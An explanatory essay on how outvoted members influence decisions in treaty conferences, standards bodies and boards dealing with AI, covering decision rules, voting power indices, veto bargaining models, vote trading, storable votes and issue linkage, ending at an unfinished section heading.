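# How minority members influence decisions in AI safety and governance bodies

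## Who counts as a minority and when it can block a decision

Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) often fall to groups whose members want different things. Governments negotiate treaties on military and civil uses of AI, national standards bodies agree on technical requirements for AI products, and company directors, some with a special duty to look after safety, vote on what the company does. In each of these groups, some members lack the votes to get their way. They may still be able to stop a decision, or may only be able to change some of the wording, and they usually have to give something up to do either.

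Whether a minority can block a decision depends largely on the group's decision rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a United Nations conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, because the conference could act only by consensus. Five days later the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where states can vote, and won by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) recounts both episodes.

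A *minority member* is a member, or a group of members, that cannot pass a decision with its own votes. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017), a survey of ways to measure influence in committees, opens with a council in which three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and a proposal needs more than half. None of them can pass a proposal alone, so all three are minority members, even the one with 48%. Any two can pass one together, so the member with 15% has as much influence as the member with 48%.

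Minority members are found in five kinds of body that deal with AI. In a treaty conference, the members are states, and one state may be outnumbered by a hundred others. In standards committees, national standards organisations usually hold the votes, while companies and civil society groups send experts or comments. On a company board, the outnumbered members can be directors with a mandate to protect a mission besides profit. Industry consortia grant or sell seats to firms and sometimes to nonprofits. In a drafting process, officials or appointed chairs write a text after hearing from all the participants, who have no vote.

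In any body, blocking a decision preserves the *status quo*, meaning whatever applies if the body decides nothing, so a block is most useful to a member who prefers the status quo. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus, has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. This suits states that want no new limits on their weapons, while states that want limits have the same right to object but cannot use it to obtain them.

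### Decision rules and the arithmetic of blocking

A *decision rule* sets how much agreement a body needs to make a decision. Its *threshold* is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass.

Under *simple majority*, a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. Let W be the total number of votes in the body and q the number needed to pass. A group can block a proposal if its votes exceed W − q, because the remaining votes are then fewer than q. In a committee of nine with one vote each, q is five and W − q is four, so blocking takes five members, which is also enough to pass a proposal. When the number of equal votes is odd, a minority therefore cannot block under simple majority.

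A *supermajority* rule sets a higher threshold. If the same committee raises its threshold from five votes to six, W − q drops to three, so four members can block the other five. Those four are a *blocking minority*, a group with more than W − q votes, which is enough to block a proposal, but fewer than q, which is too few to pass one. Many rules count only the members who are present and voting, so a blocking minority can be smaller when fewer members vote. Under a two-thirds rule of this kind, it needs 65 states if all 193 UN members vote, but only 51 if 150 do.

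Some bodies use *weighted votes*, usually in proportion to money or size. Changing members' quotas at the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, takes 85% of the votes. Any member with more than 15% can therefore block the change, and only the United States has that many, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. The United States can do this without any rule naming it. The UN Security Council's rules instead give each of the five permanent members a *formal veto*, a right to stop a decision alone. Napel shows that, leaving abstentions aside, the Council's system is equivalent to weighted voting in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the ten elected members has 1, and a decision needs 39 of the 45 votes. One permanent member can block a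 decision, and so can seven elected members together, because either leaves only 38 votes.

Vetoes can also expire. Intelsat, which ran the first international communications satellites, at first required important proposals to win 12.5% of the votes in addition to those of the United States. That was impossible without some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get from non-European members, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not stop it.

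A *double majority* requires a proposal to pass two separate counts. Most laws in the Council of the European Union (EU), where national governments vote, need the support of 55% of the states (15 of 27), and those states must have 65% of the population. Any 13 states can block a law, as can four or more states with over 35% of the population. Napel notes that no single set of voting weights can reproduce this rule.

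The global standards organisations ISO and IEC also apply two tests when national bodies vote on a draft. Their directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) require at least two-thirds of the votes from a committee's participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be negative. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, with 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft passes the first test at 73% but fails the second, because 8 of 30 is 27%. The directives also exclude negative votes without a technical comment. If one of the eight gave no such comment, the count would become 22 to 7, the negative share would drop to 24%, and the draft would pass.

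Under unanimity the threshold equals W, so W − q is zero and every member can block. Forethought reports that, of 266 international organisations in one dataset, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Its review cites the law scholars Posner and Sykes, who explain that a higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach, because more members have to agree, but lowers the risk that the others will exploit an outvoted member. States that fear exploitation will not join without a high threshold, but that threshold then makes it hard for the body to decide anything.

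### What "consensus" means depends on the room

*Consensus* is adoption without a vote, and bodies differ on whether one objection is enough to prevent it. In UN practice, a text has consensus when no state formally objects, and asking for a vote counts as an objection. States routinely let a text through while putting their reservations on record, and some dissociate themselves from particular paragraphs. In July 2025, the United States let a UN working group on the security of information technology adopt its final report but dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Ebo and Prizeman point out that this has a drawback for the majority too, because negotiators are less likely to treat the disputed language as settled in later talks.

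How much a lone objector achieves depends on whether the body can vote when consensus fails. The General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, and a single state can end a consensus by requesting a vote, which it then loses. The Arms Trade Treaty conference could not fall back on a vote, so objecting was enough to block the treaty there.

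Even there the point was disputed. Mexico, backed by several states, argued that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that the conference should go ahead, but the conference's president ruled against it. Three years earlier, at the climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, had overruled an explicit objection from Bolivia and declared consensus to applause. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*, a legal commentary on the 2013 dispute, notes that the president did not announce that one state could block until Russia had spoken, and then named Russia as the blocking state. This is one incident, and the president may have had other reasons, but it fits the suspicion that a chair finds it easier to overrule Bolivia than Russia.

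The term *de facto veto* is more useful if it is kept for cases where a member has no written right to stop a decision but can do so because the others need its participation. Diplomats often use it for one state's power to hold up a consensus, but where the rules make one objection decisive, that power is closer to a formal veto that every member holds. At review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, no state has a formal veto because the rules permit a two-thirds vote on a final document, but the parties have never adopted one by vote. The likely reason, according to Ebo and Prizeman, is that if the nuclear-armed states rejected a disarmament commitment, the rest could adopt it but nobody would carry it out.

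A member can also have a formal right to object but be under too much pressure to use it. *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021), a commentary on a history of consensus at the World Trade Organization, describes "Green Room" meetings where some members work out compromises that smaller states are then pressed to accept. In its account, the push for consensus in several international bodies came when decolonisation left rich countries outnumbered, so a rule that appears to protect weaker states began at least partly as protection for rich ones.

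Standards organisations use "consensus" more loosely than diplomats do. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process meant to take all views into account. The committee's leadership judges whether opposition is sustained. If it is, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and under the directives sustained opposition is not a right of veto. If the objector is not an important part of the concerned interests, the leadership records the objection and carries on. Objectors can appeal, but in practice a small organisation with a good argument depends heavily on who chairs the committee.

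The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, works by *rough consensus*. An unanswered objection can block a decision, but persistent opposition alone cannot. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the example of a protocol that a hundred participants support while a handful warn that it will congest the network. If nobody addresses the warning, there is no consensus, despite the large majority. If the group has examined the objection and has reasons to accept the problem, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objectors still disagree. Resnick argues that five people can even prevail against a hundred, if the hundred are recruits who repeat a point the group has already addressed.

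An objector at the IETF needs a sound argument but no allies, while an objector at ISO has to represent an interest that the leadership regards as important. In principle, the IETF rule is better for isolated experts, but Resnick wrote the IETF document because chairs were drifting away from the rule and letting majorities win without considering minority concerns. The rule also suits technical faults better than conflicts of values, because a group can establish whether a protocol congests a network but has no comparable way to show that it has answered someone's objection to machines killing people.

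### Counting the votes that change the result

Where members do vote, a *voting power index* measures how often a member's vote changes the result. The two best-known indices both start with a list of every group of members large enough to pass a proposal.

The *Banzhaf index*, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, counts each member's "swings", the passing groups that would fail if that member left. A member's Banzhaf share is its number of swings divided by the total for all members.

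Suppose four members, A, B, C and D, have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 6 of the 10 votes to pass. Seven groups can pass it: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and all four together. A is indispensable in five of them (AB, AC, ABC, ABD and ACD), B in three (AB, ABD and BCD), C in three (AC, ACD and BCD), and D only in BCD. Each of these 12 cases is called a swing, and the members' shares of the swings are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has one more vote than C but no more power by this measure.

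If the threshold rises to 8, only ABC, ABD and the full group can pass a proposal. A and B are indispensable in all three, C only in ABC and D only in ABD, so their shares are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. W − q is now 2, so A and B can each block alone, while C and D can block only together. At a threshold of 10, only the full group can pass a proposal, so every member is indispensable and all four have equal shares.

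The *Shapley-Shubik index* (1954) replaces groups with queues. Imagine the members declaring their support one after another, and look for the member whose arrival first brings the total up to the threshold. That member is pivotal. Four members can line up in 24 orders, and a member's index is the share of those orders in which it is pivotal. Napel gives the intuition. If the keenest supporters come first, the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic one whom the proposal still needs, and so the one most likely to extract concessions. (How large the concession turns out to be is a question for bargaining theory.)

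| Threshold | Who can block alone | Banzhaf shares (A, B, C, D) | Shapley-Shubik shares (A, B, C, D) | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | nobody | 5/12, 3/12, 3/12, 1/12 | 5/12, 3/12, 3/12, 1/12 | 7/16 |
| 8 of 10 | A, B | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 3/16 |
| 10 of 10 | everybody | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 1/16 |

The last column assumes that each member votes yes or no by coin toss, so all 16 possible splits are equally likely. The indices match at thresholds 6 and 10 but differ at 8, where the Shapley-Shubik index is higher for the two members who can block alone.

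At every threshold, D changes the result in exactly one of the eight possible line-ups of the other three members, even though its Banzhaf share in the table triples from 1/12 to 1/4 under unanimity. The share rises because the total number of swings falls, with A's swings dropping from five of eight to one of eight. Napel warns that the values no longer express a probability once they are scaled to add up to 1. Unanimity does change the kind of influence D has. At a threshold of 6, D can sometimes cast the deciding vote for a proposal that A opposes. At 10, D can block any proposal but needs every other member's support to pass one.

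### What the numbers leave out

The most obvious omission from the Banzhaf count is members' preferences. Macmillan's textbook account, *The Banzhaf Model*, notes that the count includes a coalition of Alice and Bill even if the two always vote on opposite sides. Real members also have allies. Suppose that C and D in the example always vote together at a threshold of 8. Each is a bystander on its own, but together they hold 3 votes, which is more than W − q, so they form a reliable blocking minority.

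Voting power indices also leave out money and expertise. A member that pays for the secretariat, or employs the only people who understand the draft, has no more swings than any other member with the same number of votes. The indices don't account for exit either. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, so by any index they had no power over the result, but they kept their weapons.

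The economist Max Albert argued in 2003 that the theory of power indices has no implications that evidence could refute, so it is a branch of probability theory that political scientists can safely ignore. Christian List replied, in *The voting power approach*, that Albert was right that the theory makes no predictions but wrong to dismiss it, since List saw it as a theory of measurement. Leech (2003), in *The utility of the voting power approach*, distinguished measuring the power that the rules alone confer from measuring the power that members have in practice, given their actual behaviour. Albert had conflated these two uses.

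The replies hold up as long as voting power indices are used only to design voting rules. Someone designing a safety board or a treaty body does not yet know who will ally with whom, and an index will show whether a seat with 10% of the votes has any influence under the proposed threshold. Napel concedes that the indices may help little in predicting how a particular vote will go.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a *veto player* as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes all of them will accept. Suppose a safety rule's strictness is measured from 0 to 10, and three veto players have ideal points of 2, 5 and 8, each preferring whatever is closer to its ideal. If the present rule is at 4, it stays there, because the player at 2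 refuses anything stricter and the other two refuse anything laxer. Any other rule between 2 and 8 also cannot change. If the present rule is at 10, all three will accept a new rule anywhere between 6 and 10.

If the player at 5 loses its veto, neither result changes, because at least one of the outer players always objects to anything the middle player would have blocked. Both indices would give the three veto players equal power. Tsebelis's approach shows that one of the vetoes has no effect, but it assumes that the analyst knows what every player wants, which is a strong assumption in a closed negotiation.

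### Four channels of influence

A member that cannot win a vote can influence a decision mainly through a formal veto, a blocking minority, agenda control or an outside option.

A formal veto is the most secure of these because it needs no allies or justification, but it applies in only one body. When the Conference on Disarmament could not adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty by consensus in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it with India voting against. Supporters insisted that this set no precedent, but the Arms Trade Treaty took a similar route 17 years later.

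A blocking minority fails if the majority wins over enough of its members to reduce its votes to W − q. With C and D opposed at a threshold of 8, winning over either one is enough, so even D, the smallest member, can bargain over its vote. Outsiders may also misjudge the size of the opposition. Ebo and Prizeman observe that under consensus other states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so a state that appears isolated may be voicing the objections of several others.

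*Agenda control* is the power to decide what the body considers, in what words and in what order. In the safety-rule example with a present rule of 10, the player at 2 would propose something just above 6 and the player at 8 would propose 8, and either proposal would pass. The EU's voting rule gives the European Commission some of this power, since a law it proposes needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, while a proposal that comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief needs 20. A chair can also use this power in phrasing a question. Resnick advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with an option, because asking whether everyone is happy with it brings out objections that are only matters of taste.

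Majorities use agenda control too. In September 2024 Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration on international cooperation. The African Group moved that the General Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7 with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment. It adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia could then only distance itself from the text.

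An *outside option* is what a member can get by leaving, refusing to sign or using another forum. It matters most to people who have no vote. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition of bargaining power from research on labour relations, as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees, who had no formal say in the matter, signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI contract with the US Department of Defense. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes the successes of such campaigns partly to a shared culture and partly to the scarcity of AI researchers, whom rival employers wanted. The same letter might fail if it came from staff the company could easily replace.

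## How a veto becomes a concession, and how votes are traded

A member that can block a decision often doesn't have to, because the other side changes the text first. Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, traced every bill that American presidents threatened to veto between 1985 and 2016. The threats kept out about half of the provisions they targeted, a far larger share than dropped out among comparable unthreatened provisions. The size of the concession a member can expect depends on who writes the proposal, what happens if it fails, and whether members can trade votes on other decisions.

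### Take it or leave it

Much of the later work on vetoes starts from a model of local spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In the model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only approve it or accept the fallback set by law. The same reasoning applies when a proposer faces one member with a formal veto.

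Suppose again that a safety rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10, now with a proposer whose ideal is 10 and a veto holder whose ideal is 4. The proposer knows the veto holder's ideal and makes one offer, which the veto holder can only accept or refuse.

The proposer can find its best offer by working backwards from what the veto holder will accept. The veto holder will accept any rule at least as close to its ideal of 4 as the status quo is. If there is no rule, the status quo is 0, which is 4 points from that ideal. The veto holder will then accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 points away, so the proposer offers 8. If the status quo is 2, the veto holder will accept nothing above 6, so the proposer offers 6. If the status quo is already 4, the veto holder refuses every change.

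| Status quo | Rules the veto holder accepts | Result | Veto holder's distance from its ideal | Points the veto saves its holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | only 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The last column compares the result with 10, the rule the proposer would impose if nobody could refuse. That rule is 6 points from the veto holder's ideal. The veto is worth three times as much to a member content with the status quo as to one that wants a moderate rule where none exists, because refusing would leave the second member with a situation it dislikes. In every row the veto holder ends up exactly as far from its ideal as it began, so any gain from changing the rule goes to the proposer.

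When the status quo is 7, the veto holder would like a laxer rule but can only stop the rule from becoming stricter.

If the veto holder writes the proposal instead, starting from 0, it would offer 4, and the other side, whose ideal is 10, would accept 4 over nothing. This outcome is 4 points better for the veto holder than the 8 it would otherwise have accepted, whereas the veto alone improved its outcome by only 2. A member that wants some regulation of an unregulated technology therefore gains more from being able to draft the proposal than from being able to veto it.

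Romer and Rosenthal applied this to Oregon, where a school district needed its voters' approval to spend above a statutory limit. The limit depended on the district's tax base in 1916, increased by 6% a year. In many districts it was zero, so voters who rejected the budget faced a year without schools. The model implies that these districts should spend more than similar districts with a generous limit, because their voters have more to lose by rejecting the budget. Romer and Rosenthal had not yet tested this prediction. They also warned about plans in Congress to review every federal programme from a base of zero every five years. The plans were meant to restrain agencies, but they could strengthen an agency by letting it ask Congress to choose between its proposal and no programme. By the same logic, a clause that ends an agreement unless the members renew it helps whoever drafts the renewal,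 at least against members who strongly want to keep the agreement.

The model assumes that the proposer knows what the veto holder wants. If the proposer is unsure, the veto holder has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the veto holder convinces the proposer that its ideal is 3. The proposer will then offer 6 instead of 8, and 6 is closer to the veto holder's true ideal. But if the proposer offers 7 anyway, the veto holder will still prefer 7 to the status quo. Bluffing therefore works best for a member with a record of carrying out its threats to veto. A member that meets the same proposer year after year may veto something it would rather have accepted, to keep that record. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the many later versions of the model, which political scientists have used mainly to study presidents and legislatures.

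### When the proposer can try again

Looking at only a single offer may understate the drafter's power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, analysed a proposer who can make several proposals in a row, each adapted to what earlier votes have left in place. Even though voters anticipate later proposals and the proposer cannot commit to them in advance, the proposer gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. This result requires preferences to meet a condition that holds in many settings, including the division of money.

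Suppose a proposer and two other members, A and B, divide 100 units by majority vote, and the current division gives A and B 50 each. In the last round, the proposer needs one more vote, so it offers 50 to A or B and keeps 50. If everyone expects that offer to go to A, then B expects nothing from the last round, so in the round before, B loses nothing by voting to give the proposer all 100. A and B could block this together, since they hold two of the three votes, but each knows that the proposer needs only one of them.

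A formal veto protects its holder from this tactic because every proposal in the series needs the holder's vote, whereas the proposer can break up a blocking minority by winning over one or two members.

### Dividing a fixed sum

Many decisions are about how to divide money, seats, exemptions, or the costs of complying. Economists usually study these decisions with a 1989 model by Baron and Ferejohn. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory work, describes the model. A committee of n members divides a sum of 1. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others vote. If the proposal gets the required q votes, counting the proposer's own, the game ends. If it fails, the sum shrinks to a fraction δ of its size and the process repeats with a new random choice of proposer.

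In the simplest equilibrium, the proposer secures exactly the votes it needs. A member that votes no can expect, on average, an equal share of the shrunken sum in the next round, which is δ/n, so it will accept δ/n now. The proposer gives this amount to q − 1 others and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

With five members, a majority rule and δ = 0.8, the proposer keeps 0.68, two members get 0.16 each, and the other two get nothing. Under unanimity the proposer must give each of the other four 0.16 and keeps 0.36. Before the proposer is known, each member expects a fifth of the sum under either rule, but unanimity removes the chance of getting nothing, which may be what an outnumbered member fears most. These figures assume that every member is equally likely to propose. A member that never proposes gets less on average under both rules, but under unanimity the proposer always needs its vote.

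Laboratory committees behave roughly as the theory predicts. According to the survey, proposers get more than anyone else but much less than predicted, and majority committees mostly form the smallest coalition that can win. In an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa, about 90% of votes fitted the rule that members vote yes whenever their share is at least what they could expect if bargaining continued.

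Theory predicts immediate agreement under any voting threshold, but in practice unanimity is slower. Miller and Vanberg found that three-person committees took longer to agree under unanimity than under majority rule. Talking can shorten the delay. Agranov and Tergiman let members exchange messages before the proposal. Members of majority committees wrote privately, mostly about the price of a vote, and proposers used the competition to keep more for themselves. Members of unanimity committees wrote publicly about fairness, and reached more equal divisions with less delay. But when Merkel and Vanberg made each second of talk increase the risk that the game would end without a deal, unanimity committees talked for longer and broke down more often. A treaty conference with a fixed closing date resembles this setup in some ways.

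### One veto among several votes

In most real bodies where vetoes exist, only some members have one. Winter studied this case in 1996 with a bargaining game in which one committee member has a veto.

Take three members, V, A and B, with a threshold of two votes, and let V hold the veto. When A or B proposes, it has to pay V. When V proposes, it can pay either A or B, whichever is cheaper. Let v be the share that V expects before chance picks a proposer, and w the share that A and B each expect, so that w = (1 − v)/2. V proposes a third of the time and then keeps 1 − δw. In the other two-thirds, it receives δv. So

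v = (1/3)(1 − δw) + (2/3)δv,

which gives v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). If a failed vote destroys half of the sum (δ = 0.5), V expects 43% of it. If a failed vote destroys only 5%, V expects 84%, and A and B are left with 8% each. As delay becomes free, V's share goes to 100%, which is Winter's striking result: members without a veto get nothing. V can always wait, because no agreement can go round it, while A knows that V can turn to B.

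One of the two remedies Winter examined is a deadline. Suppose delay is free, but everyone gets nothing if the talks end without agreement after a fixed number of rounds. With one round, the proposer can take everything, so V expects a third, the same as the others. Each extra round closes a sixth of the gap between V's expected share and 100%. V expects 44% with two rounds, 68% with five and 87% with ten. A short deadline therefore removes most of V's advantage, but only because V loses as much as the others if the talks fail. If V is happy with the status quo, it can let the deadline pass.

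The other remedy is to add members without a veto. If delay reduces the value being divided by 5%, expanding from three members to five, with a threshold of three votes, lowers V's expected share from 84% to 72%. That is still more than three and a half times an equal share.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested these ideas in the laboratory. Their committees had three members, with a veto player in some and none in others. As Sung's dissertation, *Essays on veto bargaining games*, explains, the money shrank by 50% after each failed proposal in "urgent" committees and by 5% in "non-urgent" ones. The equations above imply the following shares for whoever makes the proposal:

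| Who proposes | Failure costs 50% | Failure costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any member, in a committee without a veto | 83% | 68% |
| The veto holder | 86% | 92% |
| A member without a veto, in a committee with one | 79% | 20% |

As the theory predicted, veto holders who made the proposal took significantly more than other proposers, but they took a smaller share than predicted. When the experimenters separated the right to propose from the right to veto, the veto mattered more. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than members with one.

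The theory wrongly predicts that the first proposal always passes. Committees with a veto player took longer, especially when delay cost little, mostly because proposers without a veto could not get their first offers accepted. The bottom right cell of the table shows a possible reason. Under the theory, a proposer there should keep only 20% of the money and offer nearly all the rest to one other person, and may well refuse to do it. Students who have just met are perhaps more sensitive to fairness than diplomats are, but diplomats have to explain the result at home, which could have a similar effect.

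When a standing body divides a budget repeatedly, each settlement becomes the status quo for the next, and a veto holder never has to accept less than it already has. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* shows that the veto holder's share need not keep growing, using a model in which three players split a budget in every period. If the two members without a veto are patient and start with large shares, each refuses to help the veto holder take the other's share, because the one who helped would be next. This protection depends on the starting shares, so members without a veto should care a great deal about the first settlement.

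Sometimes committee members want the same thing but have different information about whether a proposal will achieve it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, ran experiments on this kind of committee and found that majority rule with a right of veto did better than plain unanimity. Under unanimity, any no vote defeats the proposal, so a member with mild doubts must either hide them or block it. With a separate veto, that member can vote no and leave the decision to the majority. But the framing of the rule affected how people used it, so a body that adopted this arrangement could not assume that members would save their vetoes for serious cases.

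### Trading votes

A member without a veto can still get something it wants through *vote trading*, in which each side supports the other's proposal on the issue it cares about less.

Suppose three members, P, Q and R, decide by majority on two measures. Measure 1 would give P a gain of 6 and Q and R a loss of 2 each. Measure 2 would give Q a gain of 6 and P and R a loss of 2 each. Both measures fail by two votes to one, and no one gains or loses. Then P promises to vote for measure 2 if Q votes for measure 1. Both measures pass, and P and Q each gain 6 and lose 2, for a net gain of 4. R, who took no part in the deal, loses 4. The three still gain 4 in total, because each measure's benefit to its supporter is larger than the others' combined loss.

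If R's loss rises to 5 per measure, P and Q still make the same trade and gain 4 each, since neither has a reason to care about R's loss. R loses 10, so the total is −2.

In this second version, P and R, and Q and R, may also have deals to make. Suppose each of the three pairs has two such measures and trades votes on them, and each trade leaves the third member 10 worse off. Every member gains 4 from each of its two trades and loses 10 from the trade it was not part of, so all three end up at −2. Everyone would have been better off if nobody had traded, but a member that refuses on its own gives up its gain of 8 and still loses the 10. William Riker and Steven Brams described this in 1973 as the paradox of vote trading. It shows that a deal can benefit everyone who signs it and still be bad for the committee.

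A member left out of a trade can sometimes break it. In the original example, R can offer to vote for measure 1 if P breaks its promise and votes against measure 2. P then gets 6 instead of 4, and R loses 2 instead of 4. But Q and R would then both prefer to defeat measure 1 as well, which would return all three members to where they began. For every possible outcome, there is another that two members would both prefer.

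The circle exists because P can change its mind. In a theory of vote trading published in 2019, Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey assumed that people could hand their votes to each other. If Q gives P its vote on measure 1 and receives P's vote on measure 2, each holds two of the three votes on the measure it wants, and R can no longer tempt either of them. Casella and Palfrey proved that this kind of trading can always reach a point where no further trade would benefit those making it. In their laboratory experiments, the votes that people held at the end moved towards such points. Delegates to real bodies can seldom hand over a vote, and a promise to vote a certain way is a poor substitute because they can break it.

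### Saving votes for what matters most

A minority that the same majority outvotes on every issue has nothing to trade. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example in which 55 people want to pass three proposals and 45 want to stop all three. The majority cares most about the first proposal and the minority about the third. If the third passes, each member of the minority loses 3 and each member of the majority gains 1, so stopping it is worth 135 in total to the minority and passing it is worth 55 to the majority. But the majority has the votes to pass all three, so none of its members has any reason to make a deal.

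*Storable votes* are a remedy that treats every voter alike. Everyone gets the same number of votes and decides how many to cast on each question. A minority can then save its votes for a decision it feels strongly about and outvote the majority there, if the majority does not care enough to use its own votes on it.

Casella and colleagues tested this with 167 students at three American universities, mostly in committees of three against two. Each committee voted on two proposals. Members had one ordinary vote on each proposal and two bonus votes to use on either. The computer told them how much each proposal was worth to them, but revealed the second value only after the first vote. Where all members of a group had the same value, the two-person minority's best plan was to save its bonus votes if the first proposal was worth less than half of the maximum, and otherwise to cast all of them,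 making six votes. The majority's best plan was to cast five votes when it cared little and seven when it cared a lot. The minority would then win the first vote, by six to five, when it cared strongly and the majority did not. Over both proposals it should win a quarter of the time.

Minorities of this kind actually won between 22% and 26% of the time, compared with zero under ordinary majority voting. They earned 32% to 44% as much from the votes as majority members did. When each member's value was drawn separately, so that allies disagreed about which proposal mattered more, two-person minorities won only about 15% of the time. Agreeing on priorities therefore helped minorities considerably, apart from the number of votes they held.

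Storable votes had a small effect on the two groups' combined result. On a scale where 0 is what random decisions would achieve and 100 is the best possible result, they did 2 points better than majority voting when allies shared the same values and 10 points worse when they did not. That loss was small compared with how much the minorities' position improved.

Storable votes also have a limit that matters in large bodies. In this design, a united majority more than one and a half times the size of the minority can win both votes whatever the minority does. A minority of two therefore has a chance against a majority of three, but not against a united majority of four. Larger stocks of votes can help the minority only if it concentrates them. If everyone spreads their bonus votes evenly, the result is the same as under majority rule.

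A companion study, *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008), used field data instead of students to estimate the effect of a single bonus vote. A minority with particularly intense preferences would win at least one contest with a probability of 15% to 30%. When it did win, the total benefit to voters would rise with a probability of 85% to 95%.

Members of consensus bodies do something similar without the formal rule when they object to one paragraph and let ten others pass. But they have no fixed number of objections, so other members can't see how many a delegation has left, and a delegation that objects to everything loses only goodwill.

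### Linking issues

*Issue linkage* combines separate issues in one deal, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. It has the same effect as vote trading, except that members vote once on the whole package. If P and Q put their two measures into a single proposal, it passes by two votes to one, and neither has to trust the other.

Under majority rule, P and Q can ignore R's losses, but if R has a veto, they have to compensate it. When R loses 2 on each measure, P and Q gain 8 between them, so they can give R something worth 4 on a third issue and still have 4 left. When R loses 5 on each measure, they would need 10 and have only 8, so the package fails, as it should, because the three together would lose more than they gained. A veto can therefore block packages that leave the committee as a whole worse off, which the paradox of vote trading shows that free trading cannot do. However,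 R may hold out for more than 4.

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that governments link issues in much this way because they find it awkward to pay each other cash. A state that gains from an agreement can seldom pay a state that loses by it, but it can give way on another subject. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a similar effect in a laboratory study by Christiansen and colleagues, in which three people had to agree on a policy, sometimes with a sum of money to divide as well. When there was money to divide, first proposals were much more likely to pass and the group as a whole was generally better off. But the policy also moved away from the middle member's ideal towards one of the extremes.

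Adding issues can also prevent an agreement. James Sebenius showed in 1983 that an extra issue may make a deal possible or impossible, depending on what each side would lose. Two parties who would each gain 1 point from an agreement will not sign it if someone adds a clause that would make one of them lose 5 points.

Linkage may also be a threat with little exchange. Fox and Polborn (2022) recall how Republicans in the US Congress in 2013 refused to raise the limit on government borrowing unless President Obama accepted cuts to benefit programmes. Both sides wanted to avoid a default, so the Republicans were offering only what they already wanted. In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, they were trying to lower the status quo to 0 to get an 8. Obama said that he would not negotiate "with a gun at the head of the American people", and Congress lifted the limit that October without the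 cuts. Giving in to such a threat encourages the other side to repeat it, so the target has a reason to refuse even when giving in would do less harm this time.

### How strong states steer a consensus

A consensus body's texts often do not reflect what its weakest members will accept, even though every member can object. Richard Steinberg's 2002 study of world trade talks, *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, explains why. States with large markets, chiefly the United States and the European Community, kept to the rule of consensus and found its formal equality useful. They used long, open discussions to learn what every other government wanted and would tolerate, and a text that nobody had opposed looked legitimate. When it was time to close a deal, they used their power outside the meetings.

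At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, the United States and the European Community presented the results as one package that came with membership of the new World Trade Organization. The package included rules on intellectual property that many developing countries had opposed. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old trade agreement, the GATT of 1947, so a country that refused the package would lose that agreement's guarantees of access to the two largest markets in the world. It could still object, but objecting would now leave it much worse off than before.

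This is the opposite of being a veto holder who is content with the status quo. A formal veto is only as useful as the status quo it preserves. In trade, the strong states could change that status quo by leaving, because they controlled something the others needed.

### Why trades fail

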